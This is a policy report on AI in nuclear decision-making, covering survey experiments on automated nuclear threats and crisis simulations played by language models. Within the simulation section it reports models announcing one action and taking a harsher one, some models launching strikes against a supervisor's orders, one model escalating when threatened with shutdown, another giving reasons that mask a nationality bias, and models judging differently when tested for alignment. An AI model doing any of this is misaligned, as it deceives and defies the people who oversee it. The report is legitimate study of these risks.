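Having more time does not guarantee better judgement either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The organisation accepted that hundreds of them were thieves despite substantial evidence that the software was wrong. The Post Office was not under crisis pressure, and the software was not AI.

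For officials buying a warning system, the experiments may matter most as evidence of how well human review catches the machine's errors. Suppose officials approve a system because they expect its operators to catch 95% of its errors. If the operators did only as well as the cadets seem to have done, they would catch about 69%, and roughly six times as many errors would get through as the officials had planned for. Spotting a false missile warning may be easier or harder than identifying an aircraft, so the real figure could be very different. Officials could find out by testing operators and software together, with realistic errors and a simulated enemy trying to deceive them, before they rely on human review to justify accepting a less reliable machine.

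## Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats

A leader who knows an automated launch system's exact error rate could still switch it on to frighten an opponent, because a threat is easier to believe when the person who made it can no longer back down.

### Giving up the choice

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear state is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The American economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on this problem during the Cold War, argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1980 reprint) that a state can make such a threat believable by committing itself, or arranging matters so that it would have to act. The opponent then has the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster, like a driver who has to give way because the other is visibly going too fast to stop. The state making the threat doesn't want to carry it out, and won't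 have to if the threat works.

Automated launch would be an extreme form of commitment. An officer with predelegated authority might still refuse to fire, but software would not.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to get this effect with words alone. Schelling's 1966 book chapter *The Art of Commitment* describes a 1959 meeting at which Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman against sending tanks to hold Berlin. "Our rockets will fly automatically," he said, and his colleagues repeated "automatically." Schelling noted that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could hit Washington then. Perimeter, which came later, could not make Soviet threats more convincing because it was secret.

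### Leaving something to chance

A threat can work even if the opponent thinks it will probably not lead to war. Suppose a state would gain 10 by defying a threat and lose 100 in a nuclear war, and that giving in would leave it with 0. If *π* is the chance that defiance leads to war, the state should give in when:

*(1 − π) × 10 − π × 100 < 0*

This is true whenever *π* is above about 9%. More generally, if the loss from war would be *X* times the gain from defiance, *π* has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 + *X*).

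Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day until the opponent meets the owner's demands. Each spin has some chance of setting off a total war. The owner only has to convince the opponent that he can't stop the wheel, not that he would choose war.

An unreliable launch system might therefore be a stronger threat than a sane leader. An opponent who is sure the leader would never fire may still worry that the leader's software will. It also matters little if the system sometimes fails to launch when it should, since one that failed half the time would still carry a 50% risk of launch, far above the 9% in the example.

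The risk of a false alarm puts pressure on an opponent only if giving in reduces that risk. Schelling's box stops when the opponent complies, so complying ends the danger. A system that is equally likely to misfire whatever the opponent does is frightening but gives the opponent no reason to comply. The state that owns it runs the same risk. Schelling compared this to a watchdog that is fierce enough to deter trespassers but may bite innocent passers-by.

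### A Russian threat over Estonia

Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They preregistered their experiments, filing their predictions before collecting the data. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) reports the results for two samples of the British public and one of members of parliament (MPs).

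Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In the human-controlled version, he ordered the Russian military to carry out this threat. In the automated version, Russia's AI would launch by itself if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version, the system was on.

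The first survey also told people explicitly whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that wording from the later surveys because it might have exaggerated the contrast and because a real system might have an override. Members of the public read one of the two versions, but each MP read both, in random order, because there were so few MPs.

The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human-controlled one. All the figures are in percentage points.

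| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Believed chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line** | 12.3 higher | Significantly higher | 0.6 higher, not significant |
| **Willingness to back down** | 9.1 more "strongly opposed" crossing the line | Higher, but not significant | About 9 fewer supported crossing the line |
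| **Believed chance of mistaken nuclear use if NATO did not cross the line** | Over 13 higher | Significantly higher | 1.6 higher, not significant |

The effect on the public's beliefs is the most solid result, because it appeared in both surveys. The significance level reported for the 12.3-point effect implies a 95% confidence interval no wider than about 5 to 20 points. The evidence that the public would back down is weaker. In the first survey, strong opposition to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%, with a confidence interval of roughly 4 to 14 points for the increase. But overall support for crossing it stayed between 42% and 47%, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second survey, the difference in willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

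The nine-point change among MPs amounts to a net shift of about ten people, and the reported significance level (p ≈ .02) implies a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports the result on the full seven-point scale, where automation changed the MPs' average response by only 0.18 points.

The earlier version also compares both threats with a vaguer one, in which Putin warned NATO to stay away but did not mention nuclear weapons. Making the nuclear threat explicit, with Putin still in control, moved MPs' responses by 0.39 points, about twice as much as automating it did. In the first public survey, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after the vague threat to 56% after an explicit one. A leader could therefore get much of the benefit by making an explicit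 nuclear threat without automating it.

### Why MPs backed down without believing the threat more

MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% whether a human or a machine was in control, yet they were less willing to defy the threat when a machine was in control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the machine, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. With so much at stake, they may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome even if they did not think it was more likely.

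Another possible explanation is that MPs felt an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better political excuse for abandoning Estonia. Public fear would then matter even if politicians did not share it. There is separate evidence that politicians respond to public opinion on nuclear weapons. In an experiment described in *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog 2025), British parliamentarians and British and American officials were notably more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a non-nuclear adversary when they read that the public strongly supported it.

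The researchers also suggest that fear of accidents could help the state making the threat, but their results give this only limited support. In the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the risk by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by slightly more if it did not. On average, then, staying out of Estonia would not have seemed to reduce the risk any more with the machine in control than with Putin. The MPs likewise thought crossing the line would add about 12 points of risk with Putin in control and 11 with the machine.

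A strict calculation of risk therefore doesn't explain why either group became more willing to back down. People may have been more frightened, or assumed that Russia would switch the system off once the crisis ended. Some individuals may also have thought that giving in would make them much safer, which averages can hide. Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that belief in the threat accounts for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on the public's willingness to back down.

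The paper interprets the MPs' answers about accidents as a possible sign that politicians trust a state to test such a system before using it. That interpretation seems generous, because the MPs put the chance of mistaken use at 28% with the automated system and 26% with Putin, and so seem to have thought both were dangerous.

### Bluffing about the machine

In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on, but a real opponent would have to decide whether to believe it existed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that if automation makes threats more effective, states have a reason to lie about having it. A successful bluff would bring the same advantage without the risk that software would start a war.

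Such a claim would be hard to prove. A state could publish the system's code, but an enemy might then find a weakness in it. A similar problem keeps states from revealing their cyber weapons. The state could also demonstrate the system in a test, but it could not easily show that the system had no hidden off switch. Any sensible leader would want one, and an opponent who suspected this would have good reason to doubt the commitment.

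Some claims would still be more believable than others. Schwartz and Horowitz think opponents would take the claim more seriously if it came from a leader who was losing a war or an autocrat known to distrust his officers. Intercepted messages or reports from spies might support it. A public announcement would put the leader's reputation at stake, since a leader caught lying would find it harder to make the same threat again.

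A bluff can work even if the state it targets doubts it. In the earlier example, the state should back down if the chance of war is above 9%. So if it is sure that a real system would fire, it should back down even if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the system exists.

There is some evidence against this. In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), Dan Reiter concludes that leaders who pretend to be mad to make extreme threats believable do not succeed. Pretending to have handed control to a computer is a similar trick, and opponents may be just as sceptical. However, intelligence agencies might find evidence of a launch system, whereas they can't look inside a leader's mind.

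Bluffing about automation could lead to premature adoption, although the bluff itself gives AI no nuclear task. A rival that believed the claim might automate its own forces, and a leader whose bluff was failing might be tempted to make it true. In the cyberattack wargame, some vulnerable teams planned to announce that commanders or automated systems would retaliate, and they could have done so without changing how their forces were controlled.

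### Would a leader want to do it?

The experiments measured how the target of a threat reacts. They did not test whether leaders would want to automate a nuclear threat. Leaders might not know that automation offers an advantage, or might not think the advantage is worth the danger.

Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025) also suggests that leaders would be reluctant to automate threats, even if such threats were useful, because they want to be able to back down. He argues that this caution is why crises almost never grow into wars that nobody intended.

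His argument is also relevant to Schelling's. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* notes that Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, an assumption the historian Marc Trachtenberg has questioned. If human leaders are good at keeping control, opponents have less reason to fear that an ordinary crisis will get out of hand. Automation would then add more to a threat, but only by removing the human control that has kept crises safe.

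Survey answers are also a poor guide to what a government would do. The MPs answered alone about an imaginary invasion, few of them were nuclear experts, and in a real crisis the prime minister would make the decision. A real government would consult its allies, look for other ways to help Estonia and perhaps threaten Russia in return. Its intelligence would also be much less certain. These differences could make the effect smaller or larger. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effect "meaningful but modest".

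A rough calculation suggests that the incentive to automate might be weak for a leader with secure communications, who doesn't need automation to protect his ability to retaliate. Suppose he counts a nuclear war as a loss of 100. A system with a 5% chance of launching wrongly during the crisis then carries an expected loss of 5. If automation makes his opponent nine percentage points more likely to back down, as it did with the MPs, winning has to be worth at least 5 ÷ 0.09, or about 56, to justify the risk. That is more than half the value of avoiding a nuclear war, and few disputes are worth that much.

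If a leader wrongly believes the chance of a wrongful launch is only 1%, the figure falls to about 11. Overconfidence makes an automated threat much more tempting, though a leader can want one without being overconfident.

Even 56 is too low, because the calculation leaves out what happens if the opponent defies the threat and the machine works perfectly. The machine would then launch, leaving Putin no chance to change his mind. In the first survey, at least 42% of the public still supported crossing the line. A leader who is already losing a war and expects to lose power or his life with it is the most likely to accept that risk, because he has much less to lose from a nuclear war than the 100 in the example.

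## Crisis simulations played by language models

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states and recorded what they do in a crisis. These simulations can test whether the models are fit to advise the people who make nuclear decisions. They cannot show whether states will bring AI into nuclear command, because no official decides anything in them.

An imaginary crisis has no correct answer, so researchers cannot count a model's mistakes as they counted the cadets' mistakes about aircraft. They can instead test whether a model gives the same advice when asked again, and whether its advice changes for reasons that should not matter. A model that fails those checks is unreliable even if nobody knows the right advice.

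### The first games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of invented nations, with options ranging from negotiating trade agreements to using nuclear weapons. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers were worried by some of the reasoning the models generated, such as appeals to the advantage of striking first.

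Lamparth and colleagues had language models play the same ship-defence game as their human experts. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed significantly on individual actions. When a model wrote out a discussion among imaginary players, they hardly disagreed, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. An official who asks a model to argue several sides of a question may therefore hear less disagreement than from a real staff.

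GPT-4 was more cautious than a human team in a crisis game at George Mason University in December 2023. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game, in which the two separately played senior American officials in an adapted version of Hoover's Taiwan scenario. An American destroyer had broken down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces were blocking its rescue. The human team threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. GPT-4 mostly recommended high-level talks and defensive measures. It also suggested evacuation and humanitarian plans, which the human team had not considered but said they would probably have adopted.

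GPT-4's caution did not lead to a better outcome. The people playing China attacked two of Taiwan's outlying islands when they faced the AI, but backed down against the human team. This result cannot establish that GPT-4's restraint caused the attack, because it comes from a single game and the China players were Americans who were not fully separated from the human team's discussions. Still, it shows why counting aggressive moves is a poor way to measure bad advice. GPT-4 also did not answer some of the questions it received, which was a clearer fault.

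### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had far more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347) but far fewer army divisions (16 to 140).

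Each turn had three steps. In the reflection step, a model assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own ability to judge both. It then forecast the opponent's next move and stated its confidence in that forecast. Finally, it announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess what the other would do.

The models chose from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne had given each one a hidden value, such as 100 for a maximum conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that chose the higher-valued option generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game.

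Payne also built in accidents. Any choice from nuclear signalling upwards had a 5–15% chance of turning into an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

### What the 95% figure counts

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither copy went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

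The figure may overstate nuclear use, because it seems to count any action with a hidden value of 450 or more. Two of these actions are threats to destroy the enemy's cities, which Payne had ranked above limited nuclear strikes. Claude described one such threat as staying "below actual nuclear use". Payne reports three cases in which a side made this kind of threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If all three came from games that otherwise had no nuclear use, the total would fall to 17 games, or 81%.

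Some of the nuclear use may also have been accidental. The simulation produced 46 accidents in 18 of the games, and an accident could turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a nuclear strike. Payne separates accidents from choices only for all-out nuclear war, which sides reached three times. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but it had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents escalated both to all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn of one game, and was the only one of the tournament's 42 sides to do so.

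The models also had many chances to cross the nuclear threshold, because the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 5% chance of being a nuclear strike, and the choices were independent, about 80% of games would include at least one. Payne's data suggest that 4–11% of all choices were at 450 or above, so the models crossed this threshold in almost every game but on relatively few turns. The rate per game is the more worrying of the two for a leader who would consult an adviser repeatedly during a crisis.

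The models' handling of accidents is also worrying. None ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so. Payne found that they also treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. They had some reason to, because the models often deliberately went further than they had announced. But an adviser on nuclear warning has to take the possibility of a mistake seriously, as Petrov did in 1983.

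### The effect of a deadline

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline before the 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Most ended sooner, when one side built up a winning lead. If neither side had done so by the deadline, the side with more territory won.

Deadlines seemed to greatly change how GPT-5.2 played. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time there was a deadline, compared with 17% of the time without one, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, and chose a limited nuclear strike.

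Excluding the game it played against itself, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in one of four open-ended games and all eight deadline games. Chance alone would produce a split that extreme about once in 55 times, so the difference is probably real. But the deadline may not be the only cause, because the two sets of games also had different storylines.

In one deadline scenario, the models read that the enemy was about to launch and that survival required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that the regime faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". The open-ended scenarios put pressure on leaders to look strong but did not urge nuclear use. The mineral contest is better evidence, because its text did not mention nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 still used them in both of its games. Payne acknowledges he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the scenario.

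*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides cleaner support. The paper reports 320 games. In the basic version, 65% ended in war, compared with 100% when the models knew that play would stop after exactly ten periods. This fits a standard result in game theory, which is that players cooperate partly because a rival can punish a betrayal later, and nobody can punish one in the last round. Letting the models communicate cut the share of games ending in war to 42.5%.

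GPT-5.2's opponents did not expect it to escalate as the deadline approached. Gemini twice dismissed its threats as bluffs just before a nuclear attack, and Claude once predicted a nuclear demonstration when GPT-5.2 was about to threaten Claude's cities. Both had based their predictions on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint, which had been a good guide until then. An official who had used the model only in calm conditions could make the same mistake.

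### The same question five times

Payne's tournament was small and complicated, so it could not show how much a model's choices vary by chance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by asking models simple questions many times. It is a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and sells AI products to governments.

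Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that chose one of the nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never made one.

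When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a match rate this low can still be fairly consistent, because one that gave its preferred answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give it all five times on only about 44% of prompts. Some disagreements were also minor, such as between threatening conventional force and using it.

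The larger disagreements between runs are harder to excuse. On 24% of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of prompts, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear answers. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, but neither is a reason for a model to change its advice.

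The models' choices also depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap is not necessarily bias, since a weak state may have more reason to rely on nuclear threats. When the models explained their advice to China, they sometimes cited its no-first-use policy. Sentences warning that the state's survival was in danger and suggesting a nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

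NDM Bench has no human answers for comparison. Experts might disagree with one another about these crises, and nobody knows how often a general asked the same question five times would give the same answer each time. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against treating the results as a ranking of which models are fit to support nuclear decisions.

### Asking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that the language of a question sometimes changes the strategic advice a model gives, though sound advice should not depend on it. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Launching always won the game and carried no risk of retaliation. The prompts did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent used a game because several models refused to answer when asked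 directly whether to launch.

In the version where the model's side was already winning and didn't need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet's rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. Language made little difference when Claude Sonnet's side was losing and could win only by launching. It then launched in at least 90% of runs in both languages.

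Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to think in. The model launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. This suggests the effect comes mostly from the language of the reasoning, not from a faulty translation of the prompt. In Japanese, the model often brought up the moral consequences of killing millions of people, although the prompt didn't mention them.

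Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, through words such as *hibakusha* (a survivor of the atomic bombings). That is plausible, but prompting in French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero when it was winning, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate from 53% to 100%. Prompting in Japanese is not a dependable safeguard, since five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

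The launch rates are weak evidence of how models would advise in a real nuclear crisis, because the models may have been playing to win, as a person might in a board game. A more troubling result is that telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English, when the prompt was already in English, raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. An official could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to change the advice.

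### Where the escalation comes from

Researchers disagree about why language models escalate. Panda and Reddie blame the text the models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy explain how to make threats and show resolve, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war after it has begun. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They mostly keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public text would learn the threats but not the doubts.

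Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that the design of the games influences their outcomes. In War on the Rocks, they describe a simulated crisis in which AI played two nuclear-armed states and chose each state's aims. The states found ways to avoid war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that state to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times, so the findings justify further investigation but are not firm.

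The rules of Payne's simulation support their suspicion. Choosing a higher option than the opponent generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. The models never picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but any player would learn to avoid moves that tend to lose the game. The rules may also explain his finding that nuclear threats usually led the other side to match or exceed them.

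The strongest evidence that the game matters is that GPT-5.2 took part in three of the studies and behaved very differently in each.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis, with no game to win | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state in a long contest for territory | Crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time |
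| Payne, deadline | Lead a state that loses if it is behind when time runs out | Crossed the tactical threshold 100% of the time |
| Touchent | Win a board game in which a launch guarantees victory | Launched in 100% of English runs |

The rows measure slightly different things, since Payne counted whole games and the others counted single answers. But the gap between under 2% and 100% is far too large to be explained by that difference. GPT-5.2's training text was presumably the same in every game, so it cannot be the whole explanation either.

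The choice of model also matters. In the benchmark, Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of models on the same escalation prompts and found significant differences in 27 of the 28 pairs. In the version of Touchent's game where the model's side was already winning, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English and GPT-5.2 always did. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games came from training in which the model learns to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. He thinks this training set a high threshold for escalation that a looming defeat could overcome. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI does not publish the necessary training details.

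These explanations are compatible. The training text probably supplies the strategies available to a model, later training affects how readily it uses them, and the game determines which ones succeed. League and Dawson also found signs that models sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This fits Panda and Reddie's argument better than League and Dawson's.

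League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario to separate the possible causes. The runs would vary whether the model is given a goal or chooses its own, and whether it picks from a menu of actions or writes freely. When Jensen and colleagues let models in their benchmark reject the listed options and write their own, most of the alternatives were close to a listed option. The menu may therefore matter less than the goal, at least for single questions.

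The models would not be safe advisers even if their aggression turned out to come from the goal they were given rather than from a natural tendency toward war. Real leaders have goals, and a president who asks how to stop an invasion before the capital falls gives the model an objective and a deadline. Designers of a warning or planning tool would have to assume that users will ask such questions.

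### Tests of newer models

These larger studies all used models that companies have since replaced, and they give little reason to assume that newer models will be more reliable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices. Some of the models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

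One informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), posted in November, used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok, Mistral and Kimi. In one scenario, an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck the battery in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese.

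Reversing the roles gave a similar result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China. A gap that large in that direction would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 times. The model never gave the enemy's nationality as its reason. It called the strike proportionate when playing the United States, and argued that deliberately killing civilians was wrong when playing China. Someone who read only one of these explanations would probably find it sensible.

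The strike was conventional, and Fitoussi tried few variations of the wording. The pattern did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same family, and it was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using a model's written reasoning to check its advice. Earlier experiments found that people rely on machine advice more readily when it includes extra detail, and here the detail would have hidden the cause of the decision.

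In another of Fitoussi's scenarios, an AI had to respond to a minor naval incident. All five models chose to de-escalate. When he added that parliament would permanently shut down the AI if it de-escalated again, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the other models almost always still de-escalated. A model connected to official documents might come across plans to replace it, even though nobody would deliberately write such a threat into a nuclear planning tool.

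A test may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. According to *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), models' judgements about war depend partly on whether they are being tested for alignment. The models in Touchent's study were willing to play a nuclear board game, but several would not answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Laboratory results, whether restrained or alarming, may therefore not carry over to a command centre.

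### What inconsistency means for an adviser

The randomness is the easiest part of the problem to reduce. Engineers can make a model's answers less variable, or staff can ask several times and take the majority view. But taking the majority reinforces whatever the model already tends to recommend, whether or not it is right. If a model gives a bad answer 20% of the time, and its runs are independent, a majority of five will be bad only about 6% of the time. If it gives the bad answer 60% of the time, the majority will be bad about 68% of the time.

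A model's consistency therefore does not show that its recommendations are sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the benchmark's escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often. League and Dawson make a similar point about wargames. Running one model a thousand times measures its tendencies precisely, but researchers need something outside the model to judge whether those tendencies are sound, and for nuclear war they have no record of right answers.

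Asking a second model would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same writing on nuclear strategy, so they could agree because they share the same mistakes. Disagreement would be more informative, because the staff would learn that the question was difficult. Varied answers from a single model could also reveal this, but only if somebody had time to ask more than once and showed the leader all the answers.

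In a crisis, people might pick whichever of a model's answers they wanted to hear. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five officers ask it separately, there is a 67% chance that at least one will receive that recommendation. An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one. The leader might then see one page of confidently worded advice and never learn that most of the other answers were different.

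Sensitivity to the situation is harder to fix than randomness, because repeating the same prompt does not reveal it. A military could test a model for months in ordinary exercises and see only restraint, as an observer would have seen from GPT-5.2 in most of Payne's open-ended games. Officials would then have good evidence of how the model behaves when there is plenty of time, but they would be overconfident if they expected the same advice with missiles apparently on the way and ten minutes to decide.

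## What nuclear-armed states have built and promised

As far as outsiders can tell, no nuclear state has put a language model into its nuclear command, but the United States, at least, already uses older kinds of AI there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 officials, academics and other specialists, who broadly agreed that the US military already used AI for early warning and signals processing. The clearest example was fixed-rule software that merges data from several command centres. Participants thought the Pentagon was probably exploring machine learning too, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI.

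Participants said adoption had been slow because much of the equipment is too old to run modern AI and because the people responsible for nuclear command dislike taking risks with it. The old equipment will not be an obstacle forever. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034, or about $15 billion a year. The money is for things like warning satellites, communications satellites and airborne command posts, not AI specifically, but some of the new systems could run software that the old ones could not.

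Choices made in this round of modernisation could last a long time. In 1989 the US Navy received the first of its current aircraft for relaying orders to submarines, and it plans to keep flying them until 2038. If engineers now design a warning network around one program that merges all the satellite and radar data, a later government that regrets the decision may need decades to undo it.

### American programmes, task by task

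Machine learning has advanced furthest in early warning. Besides the FORGE system for satellite data, examples include software that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the Space Force discard false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, announced plans for a more ambitious tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss.

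The Northrop software seems the safer of the two. Developers have plenty of real data on harmless objects, and an officer can check a discarded track against the original readings if the software keeps them. Analysts would find it much harder to check a connection they would have missed themselves. Agahi also points out that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military circumstances that the software may have no data on.

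Missile defence could push early warning towards more automation. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators that an American interceptor in space might one day hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. That would leave too little time for the kind of check officers made in the false alarm of November 1979, when they took several minutes to establish that there was no attack. Mistakenly firing an interceptor would be far less serious than mistakenly launching a nuclear weapon, but some radars already serve both missile defence and nuclear warning. Software built to meet the faster deadline could therefore end up supplying the president's warning as well.

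Little is publicly known about AI in network defence beyond the work that Scharre and Depp mentioned to War on the Rocks (2026). Congress requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack, but the Pentagon has good reason to keep the details secret.

The evidence on planning and decision support consists mostly of statements of intent. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the full statement, which Hays reproduces, Cotton asked for data scientists and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, so adoption was evidently incomplete. In August 2026 his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed integrating AI among current modernisation projects, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. Neither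 statement specifies which tasks AI would do.

People disagree about the effect of using AI to "accelerate" decisions, as Cotton put it. Supporters of AI in nuclear command usually argue that faster analysis would leave a president more time to think. But some participants in the 2025 workshop feared that it would encourage quicker decisions instead, and a rival that expected faster decisions might speed up too.

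There is no public sign that the United States has automated any part of launching nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy at the White House under President Biden, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that no US nuclear delivery system has the kind of autonomous capability he could imagine existing in 30 years.

### Slow in nuclear command, fast around it

This record fits Scharre and Depp's judgement that the Pentagon is giving nuclear AI lower priority than AI for intelligence analysis, conventional planning and operations, and office work. But The New Republic examined contracts, government documents and commanders' statements in 2026 and concluded that the AI used in the war with Iran was now coming to the nuclear arsenal.

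Much of its evidence concerns tools that predict what an enemy will do. Rhombus Power, an AI company, has won a $200 million Air Force contract for a platform for "strategic decision making", and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client it has not named. Its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate and the rest, about 19 a day, were wrong.

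Even the 78% figure means little unless we know what the software was predicting. North Korea does not launch missiles on most days, so a program that predicted "no launch" every morning would probably be right more than 78% of the time and still be useless. Rhombus also says that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan it identified harmless activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear preparations. If that is right, the software reduced the danger of war, but the claim comes from the company that sells it.

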